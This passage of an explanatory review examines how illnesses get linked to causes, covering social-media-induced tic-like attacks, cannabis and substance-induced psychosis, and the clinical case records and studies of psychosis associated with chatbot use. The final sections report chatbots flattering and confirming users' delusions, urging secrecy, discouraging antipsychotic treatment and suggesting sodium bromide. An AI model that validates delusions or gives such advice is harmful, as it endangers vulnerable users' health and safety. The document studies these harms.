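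The videos clearly shaped the content of the symptoms, and they may also have shaped their form. In delusions about machines, technology supplied the subject of the belief. Here it may have influenced which kind of symptom a distressed teenager developed, so that someone who might otherwise have had functional seizures or a tremor had tics instead. This would fit the finding that 32% of the registry patients also had other functional symptoms, which suggests that their vulnerability was not specific to tics. It is still unknown whether the videos made anyone ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

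Some outbreaks may have spread without videos. When eight girls at a Minnesota high school developed tic-like attacks in autumn 2021, public health investigators concluded that the girls had probably picked them up from one another.

### How patients recovered

At follow-up, most patients had improved but still had symptoms. *Long-Term Follow-Up of Patients with Mass Social Media-Induced Illness* (Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) covers 30 of the Hannover clinic's 53 patients, after an average of 26 months. Seven had no symptoms, 19 had improved, four had not changed and none had got worse. These findings are limited because patients or their carers made the ratings and the other 23 patients did not take part.

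Results elsewhere were more mixed. About three-quarters of 56 adolescents in Boston had improved after roughly 17 months. In Calgary, symptoms among 83 patients eased over a year, but between 19% and 25% got worse in each six-month period. At another London hospital, about two-thirds of 43 patients had improved or recovered, but the share with other functional symptoms had grown from 60% to 75%, so some had developed new symptoms in place of their tics or alongside them.

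If the videos were keeping people ill, patients who cut down on social media should have improved more. In Hannover, the 12 who had cut down reported an average improvement of 73%, compared with 65% both for the 11 whose use had not changed and for the seven who now spent more time online. The difference was not significant in groups this small, and the researchers had asked about all social media, not tic videos in particular. The videos could also have started the attacks without being needed to sustain them.

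In Boston, patients improved about equally often whichever treatment they had, and in Hannover improvement was not clearly related to therapy. Nobody has run a randomised trial. Many patients also recovered as schools reopened and pandemic restrictions ended, so the follow-up studies cannot show whether they recovered because the pandemic eased or because the illness resolved on its own.

### Looping effects

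The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking argued in the 1980s and 1990s that classifying people differs from classifying things. Calling a particle a quark doesn't change how it behaves, but a person who learns about a diagnosis may start to think it describes her and behave differently, and others may treat her differently. Experts then find that the people they study no longer match the description, so they revise it, and the new description affects people in turn. Hacking called this a looping effect. One of his main examples was multiple personality. As the diagnosis became famous, patients reported more and more personalities, and doctors came to expect them.

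The tic-like attacks show much of this loop. The patients took up the popular picture of Tourette syndrome, which differs from the medical one. *Tourette syndrome research highlights from 2021* reports that Olvera and colleagues found obscene words or gestures in more than half of the popular "Tourette" videos they examined on TikTok. Of the 32 German patients, 97% had obscene or socially inappropriate symptoms, compared with 28% of 1,032 Tourette patients at the same clinic. Eleven of the 32 had presented their own attacks as tics on social media, where other viewers could copy them.

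Andersen and colleagues point out that experts have also changed how they define tic disorders. Specialists used to accept sudden onset, complex movements and self-injury as unusual forms of a tic disorder, but many now treat them as signs of a functional problem. This leaves Tourette syndrome as a narrower and milder condition than before.

It is less clear whether the diagnostic category itself influenced the patients. People can copy a movement without knowing what it is called. Children with Tourette syndrome pick up new tics from each other at summer camps, and the girls in Minnesota may have done something similar. A looping effect requires that patients responded to the idea of having Tourette syndrome, which would not mean that they were pretending. The names they first gave their condition suggest that some responded this way, as does the fact that five of the 32 still insisted they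 had Tourette syndrome after the clinic told them otherwise. Corzine and Roy (2024), in *Inside the black mirror*, conclude from a review of the literature that a diagnosis can become part of a person's identity and a way to belong to a group online. But nobody appears to have recorded what patients believed about Tourette syndrome before they fell ill.

The case does not show that naming an illness makes it spread, either. Patients also learned the name "functional", and a few seem to have benefited. Four of the 32 improved markedly as soon as they heard the diagnosis, and at the later follow-up 11 of 30 said that knowing the diagnosis had helped. Hartung and colleagues found no significant difference in improvement between patients who accepted the diagnosis and those who did not, but only seven of the 30 doubted or rejected it.

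## Substance-induced psychosis, a diagnosis defined by its cause

Specialists can diagnose tic-like attacks as functional without deciding whether videos brought them on. By contrast, a clinician who diagnoses substance-induced psychotic disorder is stating that a particular drug or medicine caused the patient's delusions or hallucinations.

More than a century ago, the German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin described a delusional illness in people who used cocaine. He noticed that most patients recovered quickly but some kept their delusions long after they stopped taking the drug, a problem that still complicates the diagnosis.

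### The criteria, one at a time

Daniel, an invented patient, is 22 and has smoked strong cannabis every evening for two years. After a weekend of much heavier use, he becomes certain that his flatmates are filming him, and he hears them through the wall talking about him.

DSM-5-TR has five criteria for this diagnosis, A to E. Criterion A requires delusions, hallucinations or both, and Daniel has both. If he had seen odd things while high but known that the drug was responsible, the diagnosis would be intoxication with perceptual disturbances.

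Criterion B has two parts. The first requires that the symptoms began during or soon after intoxication or withdrawal, or after the patient took or stopped a medicine. MSD Manuals, a medical reference work, sets the limit at one month. Withdrawal counts because some people become psychotic just after they stop using a substance. *Psychosis associated with cannabis withdrawal* (Chesney, Reilly and colleagues, 2025) found 44 such people in 21 earlier studies. A daily user like Daniel meets the timing requirement very easily, because whenever he falls ill, his last dose will have been recent.

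The other part of criterion B requires that the substance be capable of producing these symptoms, and cannabis is. *Endocannabinoids and Schizophrenia* describes a randomised, double-blind trial in which researchers injected healthy volunteers with either a placebo or THC, the main psychoactive ingredient of cannabis. THC produced delusions and hallucinations, and nobody has comparable evidence that a chatbot can do so.

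Criterion C requires that an independent psychotic disorder not explain the symptoms better. Such a disorder is usually indicated by symptoms that started before the drug use, symptoms that last for about a month after intoxication or withdrawal ends, or earlier episodes without drugs. If Daniel stops smoking and is well after twelve days, his psychosis counts as induced. If he still hears voices after six weeks without cannabis, his doctor will probably change the diagnosis, even though nothing about how the illness began has changed.

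Under these criteria, a psychosis that persists after the patient stops using the drug counts as evidence that the drug didn't cause it. If cannabis did cause someone's lasting psychosis, the criteria would tend to classify it as an independent disorder. They also assume that the patient stops. If Daniel goes back to smoking every evening, he won't have the drug-free month needed to settle the diagnosis.

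Criterion D excludes symptoms that occur only during delirium, a state of acute confusion. Someone who hallucinates in severe alcohol withdrawal usually has delirium and so gets no separate diagnosis of psychosis. Criterion E requires significant distress or impairment.

### Two claims about cannabis

Few psychiatrists doubt that cannabis can cause a short psychosis. Bramness (2026) calls this well documented in *Cannabis and psychosis* and says that most cases resolve within days. The dispute is about whether cannabis also causes schizophrenia. The THC trial could not test this because THC's effects wore off.

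Researchers often approach questions of causation with nine considerations that the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. Hill meant them as aids to judgement, and none of them is proof. Pourebrahim, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) applied all nine in *Does Cannabis Use Contribute to Schizophrenia?* and concluded that it probably does.

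Their scoring is generous. They pooled ten studies to get an odds ratio of 2.88, but one of the ten measured depression and anxiety, not psychosis. They rated the association as "strong" because every study was positive, which shows consistency rather than strength. Their most striking figure is an odds ratio of 26.7 for cannabis use at ages 12 to 19, with a confidence interval from 7.7 to 92.8. The odds ratio for use at older ages is 1.8, which is compatible with no effect.

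Larger studies show a more modest association. In *Association between cannabis use disorder and schizophrenia stronger in young males*, Danish researchers followed 6.9 million people through national registers. After adjustment, cannabis use disorder was associated with 2.42 times the usual rate of schizophrenia in males and 2.02 times in females. *The Mental Health Risks of Adolescent Cannabis Use* reports that risks were two to three times higher in regular users in early cohorts from the Netherlands, Germany and New Zealand. The association is consistent but not large. Smoking, Hill's own example, multiplied the death rate from lung cancer nine or ten times. An unmeasured difference between users and non-users could produce a doubling much more easily than an increase of that size.

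The evidence for a gradient, in which risk rises with dose, is better. Among about 50,000 young Swedish conscripts, those who had used cannabis more often by the age of 18 were more likely to develop schizophrenia over the next 15 years, and a 27-year follow-up found the same. A later study compared 901 people who had first-episode psychosis with 1,237 controls from the same areas of Europe and Brazil. Relative to people who had never used cannabis, daily users had about 3.2 times the odds of psychosis, and daily users of high-potency cannabis had nearly five times the odds.

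The link between cannabis and psychosis is not very specific. *Gone to Pot*, a 2014 review, cites a three-year study in which only 21% of the people who became psychotic had been using cannabis at the start, and only 8 of the 312 users (2.6%) became psychotic. This is weak evidence against causation, since smoking causes lung cancer even though it also causes many other diseases and most smokers never get lung cancer.

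Plausibility and analogy support a causal role. Cannabis acts on receptors that help control glutamate, a chemical messenger that many researchers suspect is involved in schizophrenia, and amphetamines can also produce psychosis. Pourebrahim and colleagues say experimental evidence is lacking because the studies would be unethical. This is true for schizophrenia, since researchers can't ethically assign teenagers to years of heavy cannabis use, but the THC trial provides experimental evidence on short-lived symptoms.

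### Which came first

Most patients used cannabis before their diagnosis, but this does not show that cannabis use came before the illness (temporality), because schizophrenia often develops over years. A teenager who is becoming anxious and suspicious may smoke cannabis to feel better, which would be reverse causation. The same family background or genes could also lead to both cannabis use and psychosis.

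Swedish researchers tried to deal with both problems. They compared people who had abused cannabis with their relatives, and allowed a gap between the first record of cannabis abuse and the diagnosis of schizophrenia. The odds ratio was 3.3 with a three-year gap and 1.6 with a seven-year gap. The drop suggests that some of the association comes from people who were already becoming ill when they used cannabis. However, a real effect of the drug that faded after people stopped using it would produce a similar drop.

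Genetic studies take another approach, using polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's inherited liability to a condition. *The impact of schizophrenia genetic load and heavy cannabis use* found that adjusting for the schizophrenia score barely changed the link between cannabis and psychosis. In the European part of its data, the score did not predict who tried cannabis or how often they used it. This is some evidence against the theory that the link arises simply because people at genetic risk of schizophrenia use more cannabis.

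But genetic liability to heavy cannabis use seems to matter too. Austin-Zimmerman, Thorpe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the polygenic relationship between heavy cannabis use and schizophrenia*, calculated a genetic risk score for cannabis use disorder in American volunteers. Among participants of European ancestry, a higher score was associated with schizophrenia (odds ratio 2.13), and the link was nearly as strong when they excluded patients with any record of heavy cannabis use (1.91). If those records are accurate, some genes that raise the risk of cannabis use disorder also raise the risk of schizophrenia in people who don't use cannabis heavily. But medical records and surveys miss a good deal of cannabis use, and the pattern did not appear in participants of African ancestry, for whom such scores work less well.

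This also complicates Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses the random inheritance of genetic variants to test for causes. If people who happen to inherit a tendency to use cannabis develop schizophrenia more often, the drug looks like a cause. *Cannabis use and risk of schizophrenia*, an early study of this kind, found a small effect of ever having used cannabis (odds ratio 1.08 for each unit on a logarithmic scale). Underwood and Hall (2026), in *Cannabis and Psychosis*, report that recent studies find effects in both directions, with a stronger effect from cannabis use disorder to schizophrenia than the reverse. The method fails if the variants raise the risk of schizophrenia by some other route, as Austin-Zimmerman's results suggest some do. Researchers can partly correct for this, but not with certainty.

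Reverse causation and shared genes probably explain part of the association between cannabis and psychosis. So far they have not explained all of it, so cannabis has not been ruled out as a cause.

### Legal cannabis in Ontario

Hill's consideration of coherence is whether a causal claim fits the other known facts about a disease. If cannabis causes schizophrenia, heavier use across a population should eventually produce more cases.

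Canada legalised recreational cannabis in October 2018. In *Changes in Incident Schizophrenia Diagnoses Associated With Cannabis Use Disorder*, Myran, Pugliese and colleagues (2025) analysed the health records of 13.6 million people in Ontario from 2006 to 2022. They counted people as having cannabis use disorder if they had visited an emergency department or been hospitalised because of cannabis. The rate of these cases rose about fivefold.

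The researchers then estimated the attributable fraction, the share of schizophrenia cases that would not have occurred without the disorder if the disorder is a cause. After legalisation, 16.7% of new schizophrenia patients had a recent record of cannabis use disorder, and the adjusted hazard ratio was 3.07. This gives roughly:

0.167 × (3.07 − 1) / 3.07 ≈ 0.11

Myran and colleagues' own estimate was 10.3%, up from 3.7% in the years before Canada began to liberalise. If cannabis had really caused those cases and nothing else had changed, the yearly rate of new schizophrenia should have risen from 53.5 per 100,000 people to about:

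53.5 × (1 − 0.037) / (1 − 0.103) ≈ 57.4

The overall rate of schizophrenia diagnoses was stable, at 53.3 per 100,000. This may not be evidence against a causal effect, because diagnoses of unspecified psychosis rose by 60% over the same period, from 33.9 to 54.3 per 100,000, and doctors may have become less willing to diagnose schizophrenia in people who use drugs. The stable rate also combines opposite trends, since schizophrenia became more common among women aged 19 to 24 and less common among people over 45.

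The change in the law is a weak test. The attributable fraction for schizophrenia was already rising before legalisation and did not rise faster afterwards. Ontario also restricted shops and products until 2020, which left under three years for people to start using stronger cannabis, fall ill and get a diagnosis. Myran and colleagues had no data on family history or genes, and they warn that cannabis use disorder may not cause 10% of cases. In Denmark, where cannabis stayed illegal, the estimated fraction in 2021 was 15% for men and about 4% for women. Hjorthøj (2025) says in *Cannabis and psychosis* that, if the association is causal, cannabis may be the most important preventable risk factor for schizophrenia yet found.

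### Hallucinogens and psychiatric history

A 2026 study of American insurance claims shows how much patients' history can matter. It compared 6,184 people who had gone to hospital because of hallucinogens with 267,282 who had gone because of other substances. Between 30 days and six months later, 16.4% of the hallucinogen group had a diagnosis of psychosis, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

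However, 19.2% of the hallucinogen group had already had a psychotic disorder before the admission, three times the share in the other group. The hazard ratio for a later psychosis diagnosis was 1.22 before adjustment, which seems low given that gap. It fell to 1.12 after the researchers adjusted for earlier psychotic disorders, and to 0.97 after they also adjusted for other psychiatric conditions, other drug use and demographics. Only 695 people in the hallucinogen group had no admissions for other substances.

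The study does not rule out that hallucinogens raise the risk. If earlier hallucinogen use had caused some of the earlier psychoses, adjusting for them would remove part of a real effect. The claims data also grouped LSD, psilocybin, ketamine and PCP, which act in different ways, and six months is a short time in which to detect schizophrenia. Psychiatric News' *Hallucinogen-Related ED Visits Associated With Schizophrenia Risk* (2024) reports that researchers in Ontario found an increased risk of schizophrenia after emergency visits involving hallucinogens. Both results could be right, because the American comparison group had also used drugs or alcohol heavily enough to need hospital care, so that study would not detect a risk shared by all these substances.

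### Induced or revealed

Many people with a diagnosis of substance-induced psychosis later receive one of schizophrenia. Three sources give figures by substance:

| | Any substance | Cannabis | Alcohol | Later diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1997–2015 | 11.3% | 18.0% | 4.7% | Schizophrenia only |
| Norway, six years | 27.6% | 36.0% | 13.2% | Schizophrenia and related psychoses |
| 50 studies combined | 25% | 34% | 10% | Schizophrenia |

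The Norwegian figures come from *Transition From Substance-Induced Psychosis to Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder or Bipolar Disorder*, a register study of 3,187 patients. Its outcome included delusional disorder and brief psychoses. When the researchers counted only schizophrenia, the overall figure fell from 27.6% to 18.8%, which suggests that much of the disagreement between countries comes from studies counting different diagnoses. Danish researchers found a rate of 47.4% after cannabis-induced psychosis, but they included bipolar disorder.

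Many of these patients may have had schizophrenia from the start, and the drug may have revealed it or drawn the doctor's attention away from it. In Norway, more than half of the changes in diagnosis came within a year, which fits this explanation. Rognli (2025), in *The transition from cannabis induced psychosis to primary psychosis*, questions whether cannabis-induced psychosis is a valid diagnosis.

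*Cannabis and Psychosis Through the Lens of DSM-5* argues the opposite from Danish data. Half of the patients who went from cannabis-induced psychosis to schizophrenia took more than 3.1 years to do so, which suggests that the first episode was a separate illness. But schizophrenia may begin well before it is diagnosed, because doctors can keep blaming cannabis for each new episode if the patient keeps smoking.

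Family history is more informative than timing. The Swedish figures come from Kenneth Kendler and colleagues' *Prediction of onset of substance-induced psychotic disorder and its progression to schizophrenia* (2019), which covered 7,606 people. The researchers scored each person's family risk of psychosis from the records of relatives, with the population average set at zero. The average scores, in standard deviations, were:

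- +0.33 for people with induced psychosis who did not go on to schizophrenia
- +0.67 for people with induced psychosis who did
- +0.77 for people with schizophrenia and no earlier induced psychosis

If drugs alone had caused the induced psychoses, the first group should have scored about zero. The second and third groups' scores did not differ significantly, although the second group should have scored well below the third if drugs had been the main cause of the later schizophrenia. Kendler's team concluded that drugs probably trigger schizophrenia in people already highly vulnerable to it.

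This makes the drug look more like a trigger than a main cause, but it does not show that these people would have become ill without it, because someone can carry a high family risk for life and never become psychotic. Doctors may also be more willing to diagnose schizophrenia in a patient whose brother has it, which would raise the second group's score.

Continued drug use could also matter. *Substance-Induced Psychoses*, a 2021 review, cites a study in which patients who gave up cannabis completely after a first induced episode had no relapse. However, the patients who managed to stop may have been less ill to begin with.

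About three-quarters of patients in the combined studies did not develop schizophrenia, so induced psychosis cannot simply be schizophrenia under another name. Yet the risk of schizophrenia was only somewhat lower than after other brief psychoses, according to Psychiatric News' *Substance-Induced Psychosis Associated With Increased Risk of Schizophrenia, Meta-Analysis Finds* (2019). The label "induced" is therefore less useful for predicting a patient's future than it seems. If Daniel recovers within two weeks and develops schizophrenia two years later, his records will contain both diagnoses but won't show whether he would have stayed well without cannabis.

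## What clinics have recorded about psychosis and chatbot use

In 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. Chatting with one feels much like talking to a person, even though the user knows it isn't a person, and he thought this conflict could feed a delusion. The review *The Parallel Consultation* reports that he was also concerned that few people understand how the technology works, which leaves room for paranoia.

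Both reasons would apply even to a chatbot that never flattered anyone. In the cases that followed, attention shifted to how readily chatbots agree with users. After a run of press reports, *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) called the warning "uncomfortably prescient". But press reports often leave out a person's medical history, so they cannot show whether the person was already ill. Clinical records are better on this point, but they also have large gaps.

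### Three patients

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional in California. She had depression, anxiety and ADHD but had never been psychotic, and she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She first tried ChatGPT after what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find.

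She stayed up another night pressing the chatbot for answers and told it to use "magical realism energy". It replied that it could never replace her brother, but it also listed traces of him online and described "digital resurrection tools". As she grew more certain, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

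The patient's delusions cleared within a week, after doctors stopped the stimulant and gave her an antipsychotic. Her outpatient psychiatrist then restarted the stimulant and stopped the antipsychotic, and she went back to using ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and needed three more days in hospital.

Ms. A relapsed after she resumed using the chatbot, but she had also resumed the stimulant, stopped the antipsychotic and slept badly. This makes her relapse much harder to interpret than the return of a symptom when a patient restarts a medicine, which doctors take as evidence that the medicine caused it. She was also using a newer model by then, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that the second delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They are more confident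 about the first episode, and conclude from the chat logs that the chatbot helped the delusion to form and was not merely its subject. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist who was not involved in the case, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a Danish student in his twenties with far fewer risk factors. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, he did not use drugs, and his smartwatch showed about eight hours of sleep a night. He was under some strain from his master's thesis, a foot injury and an illness in the family.

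Three months before going into hospital, a man uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he said later. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT's replies praised these ideas, linked them to events in the news and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He contacted several politicians.

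He agreed to enter a psychiatric ward and continued his conversation with the chatbot there, and its replies still confirmed that his ideas were real. Staff gave him sedatives, once against his will. He never took the antipsychotic prescribed at discharge, but three weeks later he had no delusions. After seven months he was well and working full time.

ChatGPT had come up in the emergency department, but nobody followed it up. About six months after leaving hospital, the student got in touch after reading a newspaper article whose author had looked for Danish cases and found none. His psychiatrist, Klaus Munkholm, then read the whole chat log. His doctors had also been considering a short-lived psychotic disorder, but the log showed how grandiose his delusions had been, and this settled the diagnosis as a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

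One case is not enough to be sure that the student would have stayed well without ChatGPT, although he is sure of it and Munkholm and Østergaard "fully agree". Mania often begins in early adulthood, sometimes in people with no known family history, and writing excitedly for hours can be one of its first signs. His chatbot use may therefore have been a symptom of mania rather than its cause. The log makes this less likely, since the delusions grew gradually out of ordinary use, but doesn't rule it out. Seven months is also too short to exclude bipolar disorder. If he has another manic episode without using a chatbot, ChatGPT will seem a less likely cause of the first.

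*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a London case in which drugs were the more likely cause. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. He then slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length to ChatGPT about what he took to be a spiritual awakening. When he asked if he had "completed life", it replied that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". It also gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

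The chatbot's effect is easier to see in the patient's treatment than in his delusions. In the emergency department he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, partly because ChatGPT had advised against it. The hospital detained him and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over two weeks, but he was also sleeping, taking olanzapine and away from drugs, so the ban may have contributed little. He also had other reasons for refusing medication, and turned down olanzapine again during a later voluntary stay, after agreeing to restrict his use of chatbots.

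The three patients received three different diagnoses that predate chatbots: unspecified psychosis, a manic episode and a substance-induced manic episode. A search for those diagnostic codes would not show that a chatbot was involved. Other published cases are just as mixed. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes another patient with a substance-induced psychosis. Pierre and colleagues mention someone who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide, a poison, at a chatbot's suggestion. The chatbot clearly contributed in that case, but only through its bad advice.

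### The Danish records

To look beyond single cases, Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of the psychiatric services for a Danish region of about 1.4 million people. The records contained more than ten million notes on 53,974 patients seen between September 2022 and June 2025. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

Researchers found mentions of chatbots in the notes of 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes separately, then agreed that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Eleven of the 38 cases involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders. Mania, obsessions and several other problems each appeared in fewer than five cases. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness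 or for company.

Eleven patients in 53,974 is about one in 4,900, but this is not the rate at which chatbots cause delusions. It could be too high, because "compatible with harm" was a loose standard. A delusion about a chatbot qualified, even if the patient would have had a delusion about something else without it. It could also be far too low, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The share of patients with any mention of one was:

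126 / 53,974 ≈ 0.23%

Actual use must have been many times higher than recorded use. In a July 2025 survey, 89% of young American adults had used a generative AI chatbot. The Danish patients covered a wider range of ages, and their records start before ChatGPT's release, but neither difference could explain a gap this large.

Staff were probably also more likely to write down chatbot use that worried them than routine use, such as asking for a recipe. So although 38 of the 126 patients had notes suggesting harm, we can't conclude that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them. The number of relevant notes rose over time, which could reflect more harm, more use or more doctors who had read about "AI psychosis".

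Østergaard said in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. His claim is a sensible reason for caution, but the records don't establish it, because the study did not compare patients who used chatbots with similar patients who didn't.

### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched their own records after noticing more patients with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The study, by Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, covered 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers kept only patients who had both a diagnosis of psychosis and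 a relevant mention of AI in their notes. This left 73 people in three groups:

| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis": chatbot use that made psychosis worse | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no chatbot use recorded | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The 28 patients in the first group are 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care, or about one in 7,700. Most of those people were never psychotic, so the share among patients with psychosis must be higher. If one patient in 20 had a psychotic disorder, that share would be about 0.26%. As in Denmark, the count includes only cases that somebody wrote down.

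The group with delusions about AI but no recorded use is the most useful part of the design, since people can have delusions about a technology they have never used. If the researchers had counted every delusion about AI, they would have reported up to twice as many cases. However, the separation depends on how complete the notes are. A patient who talked to ChatGPT all night would be in the group with no recorded use if their doctor never asked about it.

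Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. Consistent with this, first episodes were significantly more common in the AI psychosis group than in either of the other groups. But the way doctors keep records could explain some of this difference. Doctors have more reason to look for a trigger when they assess a first episode. Patients who have been in treatment for years also have longer files, which are more likely to include a passing mention of ChatGPT, so the neutral group probably contained many of these patients. The AI psychosis group was also younger than the group with no recorded use, with a median age of 27.5 against 36.5, and both first episodes and chatbot use are more common in younger people.

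People in a first psychotic episode may already have had other psychiatric problems. Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in a first episode and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. At least five must therefore have been in both groups, with an earlier admission for something other than psychosis. The study did not establish whether patients had started using the chatbot before their symptoms began.

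### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor or object

The Vanderbilt researchers also classified what the chatbot had done in each of the 28 cases. They used four roles that Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous had proposed as a more precise alternative to "AI psychosis":

| Role | What the chatbot does | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
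| Object | Becomes the focus of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over repeated exchanges | 0 |

One patient fitted none of the roles. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, gives examples of the roles. A chatbot is the object of a delusion if a woman who is already developing schizophrenia decides that it has supernatural powers, and taking it away will probably not stop her illness. It is an amplifier if a man who has been managing his illness well stays awake every night for a romance with it and his symptoms return. Torous's example of a coauthor is the chatbot that encouraged a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the Queen.

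The roles roughly match older distinctions between kinds of influence. A catalyst is a cause or trigger, an amplifier is an aggravating factor, and an object shapes only the content. Real patients are harder to sort because the boundary between catalyst and amplifier depends on what counts as a history of illness. Torous describes a catalyst case as someone with no earlier psychotic illness, and an amplifier case as someone with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. The Vanderbilt team required a catalyst case to have been healthy before. Ms. A, who had depression and ADHD but no earlier psychosis, could be a catalyst case under Torous's wording but not under Vanderbilt's.

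The difference in wording could change the result considerably. Only 11 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had been psychotic before, yet the researchers classed 18 as amplifier cases, so at least seven of the 18 were in a first episode. Some of these patients may have had early symptoms before they used the chatbot, which would make "amplifier" reasonable, but under Torous's wording they could count as catalyst cases.

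The absence of cases in which a chatbot helped develop a delusion is even less informative, because the researchers had only clinicians' notes. They would have needed the conversations themselves to distinguish such cases from those in which the chatbot merely agreed. The Danish student's chat log shows a delusion growing over weeks of exchanges, but his hospital notes alone would have shown little of this.

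After reading the news, Torous expected to see many patients, but they never came. He says catalyst cases are very rare, and the Vanderbilt figures are consistent with that. He adds that people don't arrive at hospital saying that AI made them ill. But the Danish student, whose case may be the strongest published evidence for a catalyst, didn't say so either, at least not in a way that anyone pursued.

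### What doctors do not ask

Even a doctor who asks about chatbots may not learn what the patient has discussed with them. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. A clinical note reading "uses ChatGPT daily" could describe a student getting help with an essay or a man whose chatbot has agreed for a month with his belief that his neighbours are spies.

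Researchers have proposed standard questions to close this gap. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* covers how and why patients use AI, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their sense of reality or their safety, and how it affects their daily lives. If clinics asked every patient these questions, including those who seem unharmed, researchers could compare users who got worse with users who did not. There are hardly any estimates of how many patients use chatbots for their mental health, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic.

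### Young adults at risk

To reach people whom clinics had not yet treated, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 online in July 2025 and analysed 952 responses in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. Based on a standard questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were, 28% of respondents were at elevated risk of psychosis. Most of them will never develop psychosis, since the questionnaire only identifies who might need a proper assessment.

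People at elevated risk were no more likely than those at low risk to have tried a chatbot. Among those who had, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group used one several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group. Elevated-risk users were also about twice as likely to regard the chatbot as a therapist (46.5% against 22.0%). The two groups did not clearly differ in session length.

Even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, a doctor might notice that unusually many patients with a first episode of psychosis had been talking to chatbots all day. If frequent and occasional users in the elevated-risk group became psychotic equally often, about 22% of the new patients from that group would still be frequent users, more than twice the share among low-risk users.

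Buck and Maheux also asked about delusion-like experiences with AI. In the elevated-risk group, 25.3% agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions, compared with 6.1% of the low-risk group. The researchers acknowledge that their measures may overlap. A person who scores high on a questionnaire about suspicion and special messages will tend to score high on one about the same experiences involving AI. Some of the statements, such as that AI companies use people's data to influence world events, could also be ordinary political opinions. Because everyone answered only once, the survey can't show whether the chatbot use or the unusual beliefs came first.

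### Reports from users and families

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that AI has harmed them or their relatives, collected accounts through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of these. Only six accounts described hallucinations. Four accounts from people close to a user described a death by suicide.

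These accounts show what can happen, and in more detail than most hospital notes. They cannot be used to estimate how often it happens, because people came to the site to report harm. Nobody checked the accounts against medical records, and the clinicians who read them often disagreed about whether a belief was delusional (kappa 0.52).

The accounts of new illness need particular care. The clinicians coded a suspected first mental illness in 59% of the reports from people close to a user, but in only 32% of users' own reports. The form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses, which 55% of users mentioned when reporting on themselves. Some people whose illness seemed new may therefore have had an unrecorded psychiatric history. Psychiatrists see the same weakness in press reports. Agreement between raters on whether a report described a first illness was also poor, with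 a kappa of 0.35.

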